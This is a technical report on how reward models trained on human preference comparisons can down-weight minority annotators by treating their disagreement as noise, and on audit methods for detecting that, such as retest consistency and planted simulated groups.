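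This matters when a system adds up people's rewards. Ana and Ben each contribute 0.5 for X, and Cleo contributes 2.0 for Y, so Y wins by 1.0. A majority vote would pick X.

Y is the better choice if Cleo cares four times as much as Ana or Ben. But their choices would look exactly the same if all three cared equally, with a true gap of 1, and Cleo chose more consistently, with a β of 2 compared with 0.5 for the others. X would then be better by 1, but adding up the fitted rewards would still favor Y, because Cleo's consistency gives her four times as much weight as Ana or Ben. If noisier choices were more common in Ana and Ben's group, the whole group would lose influence, just as it does when a system estimates β explicitly.

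People also get shorter vectors if they answer fewer questions. Freedman adds a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero, because otherwise someone who never made a mistake could receive infinitely large weights. Suppose someone's true gap is 2.0, so they pick their favorite 88% of the time. With the penalty Freedman uses, the fitted gap is about 0.9 after 5 answers, 1.4 after 20 and 1.8 after 100.

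### A personal model that predicts the majority

Variational models pull people towards each other as well. The training procedure of Poddar and colleagues penalizes a person's distribution of codes for moving away from a distribution that everyone shares. With few answers, the person stays close to it. If tastes follow a bell curve, the result is roughly

estimate = s × (gap implied by the person's answers) + (1 − s) × (population average)

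where s rises from 0 to 1 as the answers supply more information. More precisely, s is the information in the answers divided by the sum of that information and 1/variance, where the variance measures how widely tastes differ.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 1, so the population average favors A by 0.6. A system that starts from this average predicts correctly for a majority member from the beginning. For a minority member, it needs about five typical answers before it predicts that they prefer B, and about eight if their choices are noisy enough to halve the preference gap they imply. A model that represents two distinct groups can learn faster, but it has to identify the smaller group first.

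People often supply little data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used data from 1,287 PRISM participants who averaged only six conversations each, so a person may have said almost nothing about the question at hand.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well personalized models serve people with rare preferences. It adapted two datasets to contain groups of unequal size. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In DSP, it was three types of user, each 5% of the total. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

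| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Variational model | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| Learned code for each user | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, with extra weight on minority data | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
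| Further training on minority data only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

On Personal-LLM, two personalized methods predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than a shared reward did. Several minority scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, which can happen when a model predicts the majority's choice for people who want the opposite. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor minority results to the training data, which contains more examples of common preferences, and more consistent ones.

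Giving minority data extra weight improved results for the minority by about three points on both datasets and lowered them for the majority by two points on DSP. Training further on minority data alone helped the minority far more but made predictions much worse for the DSP majority. PAFO trains a specialist model for each group, then teaches a single model to reproduce the specialists' reward gaps. It avoided most of this trade-off, but developers must know each person's group during training.

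*P-GenRM* (2026) found no such gap on PRISM. It sorted people into groups of very different sizes, and its accuracy in predicting their choices was 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every sample did. So personalized models don't always fail small groups. But the method's own clustering produced these groups, which may not match the minorities a fairness audit would check, and the model still predicted about a third of choices wrongly.

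Training a separate model for each person removes the pull towards the average but leaves each model with very little data. On a product review task, *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that separate models were worse than one shared model at picking the review that suited the user.

### Other ways to combine people's rewards

Even perfect personalized reward models don't determine how to choose between X and Y. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical task of learning preferences from the moral choice of how to combine them, and treats giving everyone equal weight as one such choice. The table applies several rules for combining preferences to Ana, Ben and Cleo.

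| Rule | Outcome | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up rewards | Y | Strong preferences | Influence of people with noisy choices |
| Majority vote on rankings | X | An equal say for each person | Strength of preference |
| Rescale each person's weights, then add | X | Roughly equal influence | Real differences in how much people care |
| Limit each person's gap to 0.8, then add | X | Everyone else, from one dominant person | Strength of preference above the limit |
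| Help the worst-off group | X or Y | Groups that would otherwise be ignored | Some total benefit |
| Choose in proportion to support | X two thirds of the time | A share of outcomes for minorities | Consistent majority wins |

In Freedman's system, each person's reward model ranks the candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Multiplying someone's weights by ten leaves their ranking unchanged, so the length of their weight vector no longer affects the result. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) argues similarly for rules that don't depend on the scale of rewards.

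Freedman tested the system on simulated people from three centuries, described by weights on six moral values. With 20 comparisons per person, the fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs as the person's true preferences would. They misordered the rest, and those errors carry over to the ballots. Voting also doesn't correct the pull towards the average, because if a person's model mostly reflects the majority's preferences, so will the vote cast for that person.

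The voting rule can also decide the result. When the voters came from all three centuries, the most frequent winner was the same under four common rules for only one of three questions. Sometimes there is no majority winner. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no single reward can fit those preferences.

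**Rescaling.** In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked each participant about 40 questions comparing possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. The system has to balance aims such as improving survival after a transplant and reducing deaths on the waiting list. The researchers scaled each person's weights on these aims to the same size before averaging them. Their policy based on the average achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. Both scores use the averaged weights, so they do not measure any loss from rescaling.

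If Ana, Ben and Cleo's vectors all have length 1, X wins by 0.62. Zilberstein and colleagues use two ways of equalizing size, making the weights add up to 1 or making the vector's length 1, and treat them as equivalent. They are equivalent for describing one person's preferences, but they can produce different averages. Someone who cares equally about two aims gets weights of 0.5 and 0.5 under the first method and 0.71 and 0.71 under the second, while someone with a single aim gets 1 under both. The second method therefore gives the person with two aims 41% more total weight than the person with one. Any rescaling also amplifies noise, because a person who answers at random has a short vector pointing in an arbitrary direction, and rescaling stretches it to full size.

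Poddar and colleagues noticed that reward scales vary between users, which concerned them mainly because it makes training harder. They keep rewards within bounds by using the predicted probability that an option wins a comparison. X's probability would then be 12 percentage points above 50% for Ana and the same for Ben, while Y's would be 38 points above 50% for Cleo, so Y would still win overall.

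LoRe requires each person's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. This stops anyone's vector from growing very long, but it can make noise look like a preference. Suppose someone cares only about detail but chooses noisily, so that X appears better by 0.5. With the basis functions from the example, the only permitted weights that fit are 0.75 on detail and 0.25 on warmth, so the person wrongly appears to care about warmth. The constraint also prevents the model from representing someone who dislikes a quality that others like, so Freedman dropped it. A direct cap on each person's reward gap avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the level. In the example, X wins under any cap below 1.0, and Y wins under any cap above it.

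### Designs that protect groups

A system can learn a separate reward for each group and a separate β for each person within it, much as NUTMEG does for labels. This protects people who disagree with other groups, but not people who disagree with their own group. Using more groups reduces this problem but leaves less data for each one. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) used the grouping algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues to estimate the average preferences of 200 simulated people. Two groups gave a more accurate estimate than one shared reward, but three or five groups were less accurate than two.

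Chakraborty and colleagues learn a reward for each group, then train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. To show why a shared reward needs replacing, they first simulated two groups. A shared reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the other group was ten times as large.

In one test with a ten-to-one ratio of majority to minority, a model trained on the shared reward beat the original language model in 56% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45% judged by the minority's. Training for the worst-off group raised these figures to 58% and 56%. Across three pairs of groups, the majority's win rate was at most about one point lower with this training than under the best shared model. However, GPT-4 acted as both the annotators and the judge. There were also only 50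 test prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The rule also needs to know who is worst off, which people's choices cannot reveal. Ana and Ben's average reward is 0.7 for X and 0.2 for Y, while Cleo's rewards are 0.5 for X and 2.5 for Y. The lowest reward is 0.5 under X and 0.2 under Y, so the rule picks X. Subtracting 1 from both of Cleo's rewards wouldn't change her choices, but the lowest reward under X would become −0.5, and the rule would pick Y. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proved that a weighted sum, such as an average, is the only kind of rule whose answer doesn't depend on such arbitrary constants. A developer could instead measure everyone's rewards from the same reference answer, but the choice of that answer would affect who counts as worst off.

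*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives each answer about as often as people favor it, so different groups get their preferred answer at different times. If 51% of people favor one answer and 49% another, standard training can produce a system that always gives the first. Pairwise choices don't reveal exactly how many people rank each answer first, so the method uses an upper limit on that number, which is the smallest share of choices the answer wins against any rival. It then makes each answer's probability proportional to its limit. In the circular example with A, B and C, each answer has a limit of one third and appears a third of the time.

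In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, the method's recommendations beat a randomly chosen movie 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. But each movie's share of recommendations was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, while standard RLHF never recommended some people's favorites. Developers can adjust a setting to move between these extremes. With language models, the drop in win rate varied by task. When simulated people wanted different styles of answer, the method won 84.0% of comparisons with the original model, against 84.8% for direct preference optimization, and its guarantee to each group rose from 38% to 50% of the group's share. On questions about favorite colors, the win rate was 62% instead of 86%, and the guarantee was still only 9%.

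Kim and colleagues also proved that no rule can both guarantee such shares and always choose an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. Proportional choice works better for recommending jokes than for recommending medicine doses, where giving a mistaken minority its share would mean sometimes recommending the wrong dose.

The method assumes that each person has a fixed ranking and reports it without error. If Ana, Ben and Cleo chose with the noise in the earlier table, only 45% of their recorded choices would favor X. The system would then show X 45% of the time instead of 67%, so people with noisy choices would lose influence again.

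### Why an equal β is not neutral

The simplest way to avoid ranking people is to fit one shared reward with the same β for everyone. This counts every choice equally, but it still gives more influence to people who choose more consistently. Out of 100 choices, Ana picks X 62 times and Y 38 times, a net gain of 24 for X. Cleo's 100 choices produce a net gain of 76 for Y. Cleo has about three times Ana's influence because Ana's mistakes cancel many of her other choices.

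Equal treatment also discounts very strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues proved that, for data that follow a bell curve, standard fitting averages people's preferences with weights proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks a given option. The weight is largest for people whose choices are uncertain and approaches zero for people who almost always choose the same way. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 10. The average preference favors B by 2.3, but A receives 51% of the choices and wins. Raising the minority's preference from 10 to 100 would change almost nothing, because that group already chooses B nearly every time.

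Their remedy, the sign estimator, looks for the reward that ranks the chosen answer first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin. This recovers the direction of the average preference if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. With the simulated people, it cut the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and the share of questions on which they disagreed from about 13% to 8%. The method works without data on who made each choice, but it learns more slowly. The theory guarantees that its error halves with eight times the data, whereas four times is usually enough. It would also fail in the example with 70% and 30%, where tastes are not symmetrical and most choices favor A.

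Shirali and colleagues show that the amount of noise can change the result even if it is the same for everyone. In their example, half of the people give three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, at 5. With these same rewards, standard fitting ranks the first answer highest if everyone's true β is 1, but the second highest if everyone's true β is 0.5. This happens because standard fitting orders answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

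They also proved that no amount of anonymous data is enough to learn which answer has the highest average reward. One solution is to ask one person of each type the same question and keep only the unanimous results. If Ana, Ben and Cleo represent three types, all three choose Y 12.5% of the time and all three choose X 4.6% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 2.7, is 1.0, which equals Y's lead when their rewards are added up. But this method discards the other 83% of the results. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, no method that trains a language model directly on the choices can use the disagreements and still be sure of finding the right average.

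Shirali and colleagues tried this on chatbot data with three simulated types of people, who wanted long, short or medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the language model's from 67.4% to 71.7%. These figures don't account for discarded answers, since the experiment kept drawing simulated choices until the three types agreed. With real people, they suggest, it may be more practical to train a reward model for each type and average the results. Averaging would not remove Cleo's advantage from choosing consistently, though, because their proof assumes that the amount of noise in people's choices is known.

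## How could an audit detect the problem?

An auditor could check whether people with low estimates of β really do choose inconsistently. If members of a group with low estimates give the same answers when asked again, the preference learner is probably treating their preferences as errors. The auditor would also need to find out how much influence the group has lost and whether the loss changes the system's output.

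| Check | Data needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Compute each group's effective weight | An anonymous ID and group for the person behind each choice, the weights used, and a record of who was removed |
| 2. Compare β with retest consistency | Repeated questions, answered by the same people after a delay |
| 3. Ask questions with known answers | Questions whose answers no group disputes |
| 4. Test whether separate rewards fit better than a shared one | Choices from each group on similar questions, with some people held out for testing |
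| 5. Plant a simulated minority | The training code and the original questions |
| 6. Refit with equal weights and count changed outputs | The training code, a fixed set of prompts, and people from each group to judge the changes |

### Measuring each group's effective weight

A choice's initial pull is proportional to the chooser's β, so an auditor can add up the βs behind each group's choices and compare the group's share of the total with its share of annotators. Suppose a minority makes up 30% of annotators, answers as many questions per person as everyone else, and has a β of 0.97 against the majority's 2.94. The minority then supplies about 12% of the total pull. If screening had also removed a fifth of the minority and nobody else, that share would be about 10%, so the auditor should calculate each group's share of people from everyone who applied, including those screened out.

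No simple formula gives the effect of one choice on a large neural reward model, but influence functions can approximate it. They estimate how the model's predictions would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without retraining. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used them to look for biased labels. The researchers flipped some labels in a dataset of helpfulness judgments to imitate annotators who favor long or flattering answers, and influence scores identified the flipped labels better than the other methods they tried. An auditor should use the size of the influence and ignore whether it looks helpful or harmful, because honest minority choices would also look harmful if the majority supplied the examples used to judge the model.

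Outsiders often can't do even this first check. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) lists five prominent datasets that don't record which person gave which answer, including Helpful and Harmless, WebGPT and Safe RLHF.

### Comparing β with retest consistency

Retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. If someone picks their favorite with probability p, and the two answers are independent, then

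retest consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

The first term is the chance of picking the favorite twice, and the second is the chance of making the same mistake twice.

In the earlier example, two people both received a β of 0.97. The careful minority member follows their own preference 95% of the time, so they repeat 90.5% of their answers. The careless person, whose true β is 0.97, picks their favorite 72.5% of the time and repeats about 60%. The fitted model predicts 60% for both, so the minority member's extra consistency shows that their β is too low.

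About 28 repeated questions per group are enough to tell a group of careful dissenters from a group of careless people. With that many, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences need far more data, such as about 1,090 repeated questions per group to separate a group that repeats 80% of its answers from one that repeats 75%.

These numbers assume that all the answers are independent, but they may not be if people remember their first answers or always click on the left. If people copy 30% of their first answers from memory, the careless person's consistency rises from 60% to 72% and the careful person's from 90.5% to only 93%, so the difference between them shrinks by almost a third. An auditor can reduce this effect by waiting longer before asking again, hiding the first answer and swapping the order of the options. Swapping also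 exposes anyone who always clicks on the left.

Repeats from the same person also resemble each other, so twenty repeats from one person say less about a group than one repeat from each of twenty people. The usual correction multiplies the required number of repeats by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of repeats per person and ρ is the correlation between them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same formula to annotators who share a workplace. With a correlation of 0.1 in clusters of 200, a workforce of 1,000 provides only as much independent information as 48 people.

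The table shows how many repeated questions each group would need. The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.1. The middle row uses a more realistic level of consistency, explained below.

| Consistency of the two groups | Independent answers | 5 repeats per person | 20 repeats per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5% and 60% | 28 | 39 | 81 |
| 68% and 54.5% | 200 | 280 | 580 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 1,530 | 3,160 |

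Asking many people a few repeated questions each works better for comparing groups. To judge individuals, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other questions in between. With 20 repeats, the careful minority member has a 96% chance of matching at least 16 of their earlier answers, compared with 5% for the careless person.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's questions. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. But at a rate of 5%, an annotator must answer 300 to 400 questions to produce 15 to 20 repeats. PRISM participants supplied only about 30 comparisons each, so a similar study would have to pool repeats across a group.

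### Choosing which questions to repeat

Real preferences between chatbot answers are less stable than the 95% example suggests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Under the simple model above, that corresponds to picking their favorite 80% of the time, though participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change.

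In the middle row of the table, careful people follow their own preference 80% of the time. A careful person who disagrees with the majority on a quarter of the questions would then choose the majority's preferred answer 65% of the time. A careless person who chose it equally often would give the same answer again on 54.5% of repeated questions. An auditor would need about 200 independent repeats per group to tell the two kinds of group apart, seven times as many as in the first example.

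Consistency also depends on how strong a preference is. In the same experiment, people repeated 74% of their choices when they had called the chosen option "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few answers, that difference could be due to chance, but the Boltzmann-rational model predicts it. A group that received more questions with closely matched options would look less consistent for that reason alone. The auditor should therefore give each group the same repeated questions and compare people whose preferences were equally strong the first time they answered.

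Some questions make poor tests because nobody has much of a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated the same answer at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. They judged that 25 of these cases involved content, such as a routine greeting, that gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference.

Changes in a person's ratings can also mean that the person has learned. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated some of the same images again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement). The researchers concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented the community. An auditor can look for this by checking whether the ratings mostly went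 down, since random errors would move them in both directions.

Auditors have little established practice to follow. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported how consistently people answered when asked the same question again. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait before asking again. People may remember their first answer if the wait is short, and their views may change if it is long.

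### Questions with known answers

An audit can use questions with known answers to find people whom a retest would miss, such as someone who makes the same mistake every time. The simplest are questions any attentive person gets right. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were, and some of the pairs were identical.

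The same study repeated other pairs after a delay, with the order of the responses reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, while random ratings would be that close only about half the time. But different annotators agreed poorly about whether two responses had similar meanings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A reliability score based on agreement between annotators could have marked down people whose judgments were stable.

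Noticing that two responses are identical takes much less skill than spotting a false date in a long answer, so the test questions should resemble the real task in length, language and difficulty. Researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* warned that test questions will systematically miss problems if they don't represent the concept being measured. The auditor should also ask people from each group to check the answer key before using it.

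### Testing whether groups want different things

The fourth check adapts Swait and Louviere's test of whether groups differ only in scale. It compares a model with one shared reward and a separate β for each group against a model with a separate reward for each group. If the groups want different things, the model with separate rewards should better predict the choices of people outside the training data.

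In the running example, the shared reward with a β of 0.97 predicts 72.5% of the minority's choices. A separate reward predicts 95% and improves the log-likelihood by about 39 units per 100 choices. A separate reward would bring no improvement for a group that is merely careless.

The test needs people whose answers were not used to train either model, because answers from the same person resemble each other. In their PRISM study, Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the comparisons but used them to choose settings such as the learning rate, so an auditor would have to set aside further comparisons for the test. Fitting a separate reward for each group also takes a lot of data. The PRISM reward had 2,048 adjustable weights, and each additional group would add 2,048 more unless the auditor used a simpler reward.

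Separate rewards can also fit better for an innocent reason. Davis and colleagues note that the amount of error is thought to depend on the task's complexity and the number of options. If one group asks harder questions, a separate reward may partly compensate for the extra error, so the comparison should use similar questions for every group. Davis and colleagues also describe latent class models, which look for sets of people with similar preferences. An auditor without demographic data could use one to find a minority that no survey category identifies.

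The result is also ambiguous if separate rewards do not improve predictions. The groups may want the same things, or the underlying language model may not represent what one of them cares about.

### Planting a simulated minority

An auditor never knows for certain what real people want, but can invent people whose preferences are known. The procedure is:

1. Choose a reward to represent the majority's preferences, and reverse it on a quarter of the questions to represent the minority's.
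2. Simulate dissenters who follow the minority's reward 95% of the time.
3. Simulate careless people who share the majority's preferences but pick the worse option 27.5% of the time.
4. Give each simulated group a label, mix its answers into the data, and run the whole training process, including any filters.
5. Compare the β that each group receives with the true value.

A system that can tell careful dissenters from careless respondents would give the dissenters about the same β (estimated rationality) as a careful majority member and the careless group a much lower one. If both groups receive a low β, the system treats disagreement as noise. In the model that Liu and colleagues fitted to 38 features of PRISM participants, an auditor could add two features that mark the planted groups and check their coefficients.

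The auditor can then vary the amount of disagreement to see how much it lowers the dissenters' estimated β. If the majority's reward stays fixed, the estimate falls by half once dissenters disagree on about 15% of the questions.

This check needs no new answers from people and can reveal a fault before anyone is affected. But it shows only how the system would treat such a minority. The other checks are needed to determine whether a real group with a low β resembles the dissenters or the careless people.

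### Refitting with equal weights

Unequal weights matter to users only if they change what the system produces. To check whether they do, the auditor retrains the reward model with the same β for everyone, then uses each version to pick the best of several answers to each prompt in a fixed set. Liu and colleagues used 805 prompts with up to 128 candidate answers each, which would suit this test.

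Retraining a model always changes some of its picks, so the auditor needs a baseline. Suppose two equal-weight versions that differ only in the random order of their training data disagree on 5% of the prompts, while the β-weighted version disagrees with them on 9%. Then the weights probably account for changes on about 4% of the prompts. Many of these changes may be between nearly tied answers. In the film-review example from the PRISM study, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reward ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so a switch between those two answers would mean little.

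People from each group should then judge the changed answers without knowing which version picked them. If the low-β group prefers the equal-weight picks and others prefer the β-weighted ones, the weights have moved the system away from what the low-β group wants. If everyone prefers the β-weighted picks, the weights have probably removed real mistakes.

Because equal weights still favor people who choose consistently, the auditor could also try a third version, with β values based on retest consistency instead of agreement with the majority. If c is a group's retest consistency, then under the earlier assumptions

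p = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

and the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) gives β times the reward gap. For the minority member, a consistency of 0.905 gives a p of 0.95 and, with a gap of 1, the true β of 2.94.

### When groups understand the question differently

A person can answer a question consistently while understanding it differently from other people. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each would give the same answers if asked again a month later. Their disagreement would look like a difference in values, but they might agree completely if the instructions said which kind of help to judge.

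Psychologists call a measurement invariant if it works the same way in every group. They test this by looking for differential item functioning, which means that people from different groups tend to answer a question differently even though they are alike in the quality being measured. In a math test, the auditor would compare students of equal ability. If one group does worse on a problem about baseball, the problem may be testing knowledge of baseball.

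For preference data, an auditor could match people from two groups who give similar answers to most questions about quality, then look for questions they still answer differently. The matching relies on the other questions, so it fails if the groups understand most of them differently. Statistics also can't show why the groups answer a question differently. For the most thorough audits, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

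An experiment can test more directly whether the groups disagree because they interpret the instructions differently or because they want different things. The auditor randomly gives half of each group the original instructions and the other half a version that defines "helpful" precisely. If the groups agree under the precise version, the original wording caused the disagreement, and the remedy is to rewrite the instructions. If they still disagree, they probably want different things.

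### Changes in an annotator's state

The same person may also choose differently under different working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators who work under stress, or see distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They call this a rater state shift. Everyone who works under the same conditions could shift in the same way, so checking whether annotators agree would not reveal it.

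In their model, more data would not remove the effect either. If a fifth of the answers come from people in a shifted state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall rate rises by three points however many people answer. A rise from 50% to 53% increases that answer's fitted reward by about 0.12 relative to the other answer's. Training a chatbot on this reward could then enlarge the effect.

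Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The longer annotators are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional reassurance.
- In chatbots trained on such preferences, the reassuring style is strongest in replies about trauma or loneliness and weakest in replies to neutral questions.
- Chatbots trained by annotators under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts.
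- Affected chatbots offer more validation of people's feelings relative to practical suggestions.
- In borderline safety cases, affected chatbots tend to offer support instead of a standard refusal.

A proposed audit would look for traces of the problem in chatbots. It would use 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five replies per prompt from each model. Software would then measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings. The planned pilot covers three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, and has no reported results yet.

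The pilot could show whether the measurements work, but not whether annotators' stress affects chatbots. GPT-4o, not people, rated the new comparisons used in Tulu's preference training. Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Most of the evidence that data workers suffer psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers.

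A fairness audit should still cover working conditions, because companies may assign them unevenly. If a contractor in one country handles most of the distressing prompts, those prompts could explain a low β for that country. Annotators who answer a question twice in the same state may also repeat a distorted choice. The auditor should therefore record time on task and recent content, assign prompts at random where possible, and place repeated questions at different points in people's shifts.

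### Measuring inequality between individuals

An auditor without group labels can still measure how unevenly a reward model serves individuals. Gowaikar and colleagues adapted measures of income inequality by replacing each person's income with how accurately the model predicts their choices. They tested the measures on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images. The table compares CLIP, a general image model, with PickScore, a version trained on Pick-a-Pic choices. It covers users who appeared in the training data and had more than 20 test choices.

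| Measure | What it describes | CLIP | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | How often the model predicts a person's choice | 51% | 65% |
| Largest gap | Best-predicted person minus worst-predicted | 92 points | 92 points |
| Gini coefficient | Inequality across everyone, where 0 is perfect equality | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Atkinson index | How far the worst-predicted person falls below average, from 0 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
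| Kuznets ratio | Accuracy for the best-predicted fifth divided by accuracy for the worst-predicted fifth | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Training on people's choices raised average accuracy and made it more equal by the Gini and Kuznets measures, but it did not improve accuracy for the worst-predicted person. An Atkinson index of 0.95 implies that this person's accuracy was about 3%. A model would predict a random chooser correctly about half the time, so this person probably had opposite tastes or often declared ties that the test counted as errors.

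Chance explains only part of the spread in accuracy between people. With 21 independent test choices per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points, but PickScore's was 18. The results for all users look far more unequal, with a Kuznets ratio of 8.1, but they include people with very few test choices.

Low inequality doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Gowaikar and colleagues also used 22 people's comparisons of public spaces in Montreal. The Gini coefficient was about 0.01, but the models predicted 50% to 52% of choices, so they were about equally inaccurate for everyone. On a dataset of joke ratings, Mehestan scaling lowered the Gini coefficient of people's prediction errors from 0.14 to 0.10, but the average error rose from about 0.27 to 0.89. Part of that increase may come from a change in the rating scale.

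These measures also can't show whether a model predicts someone's choices poorly because it neglects their preferences or because their choices are noisy. Retest consistency can correct for this, because the formula for p in the previous check gives the highest accuracy any model could reach for that person. A model could predict up to 95% of the careful minority member's choices, but the shared reward predicts only 72.5%. For the careless person, both figures are 72.5%. With enough repeated choices to estimate each person's limit, an auditor could apply the inequality measures to the gap between that limit and the model's accuracy.

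### Reading the results together

No single result identifies why a group has a low β. The remedy depends on the cause, and managers who guess at it can do harm. *Data Annotation as Measurement* describes managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay many annotators, although the instructions or the material were probably unclear.

| Pattern in a group with low β | Likely diagnosis | Reasonable response |
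|---|---|---|
| Low retest consistency and many errors on known answers | Noisy choices | Improve the interface or workload, and collect more answers |
| High retest consistency, few errors, and a separate reward fits better | Different preferences treated as error | Stop using β to reduce the group's weight, and consider a separate reward |
| High retest consistency but many errors on known answers | Stable mistakes, such as misreading | Offer translation, training or clearer material |
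| High retest consistency, and the disagreement disappears with clearer instructions | A different understanding of the question | Rewrite the instructions and ask again |
| Low retest consistency only on close or conflicting options | Mild preferences, or options that people can't rank | Allow ties and "cannot judge" |
| Answers that shift late in a session or after distressing tasks | Working conditions | Change the conditions and repeat the test |
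| High retest consistency and few errors, but a separate reward fits no better | Possibly a reward model that can't represent what the group cares about | Try a richer model before drawing conclusions |

The planted minority and the equal-weight refit show how urgently to respond. A system that gives planted dissenters a low β is faulty even if the fault currently harms no real group. If refitting with equal weights changes almost no outputs, the fault has had little effect on the prompts tested so far.

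### Missing data, small groups and stable mistakes

Many companies don't know their annotators' religion, disability or first language, and some annotators will not want to say. With only anonymous IDs, an auditor could still run the retest, search for hidden groups and measure inequality between individuals, but could not tell whether the people who lose influence mostly belong to, say, one religion.

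Some groups are too small to test even with good records. PRISM had 1,500 participants, of whom 21 were Buddhist, Hindu or Sikh and 13% were aged 55 to 64. If age and religion were unrelated, about three people would belong to both categories. If each answered 20 repeated questions, the total would be 60, fewer than the 81 needed for the easiest comparison in the table. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tested all 38 PRISM features at the 5% level would expect to find about two apparent differences even if none existed.

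Members of small groups are also the easiest to identify. A record that combines someone's age, religion and location with their answers about abortion or politics could expose them even without a name. An independent auditor could hold the demographic data separately and publish results only for groups above a minimum size, but the published results would then omit the smallest minorities.

Finally, stable answers can still be wrong. Many people who believe a common medical myth will pick the answer that repeats it every time. A retest would show a consistent preference, and a separate reward would fit it well. An auditor can expose such a mistake by asking questions with known answers. But when an answer mixes facts with values, as advice about risk often does, there may be no answer key that every group accepts.
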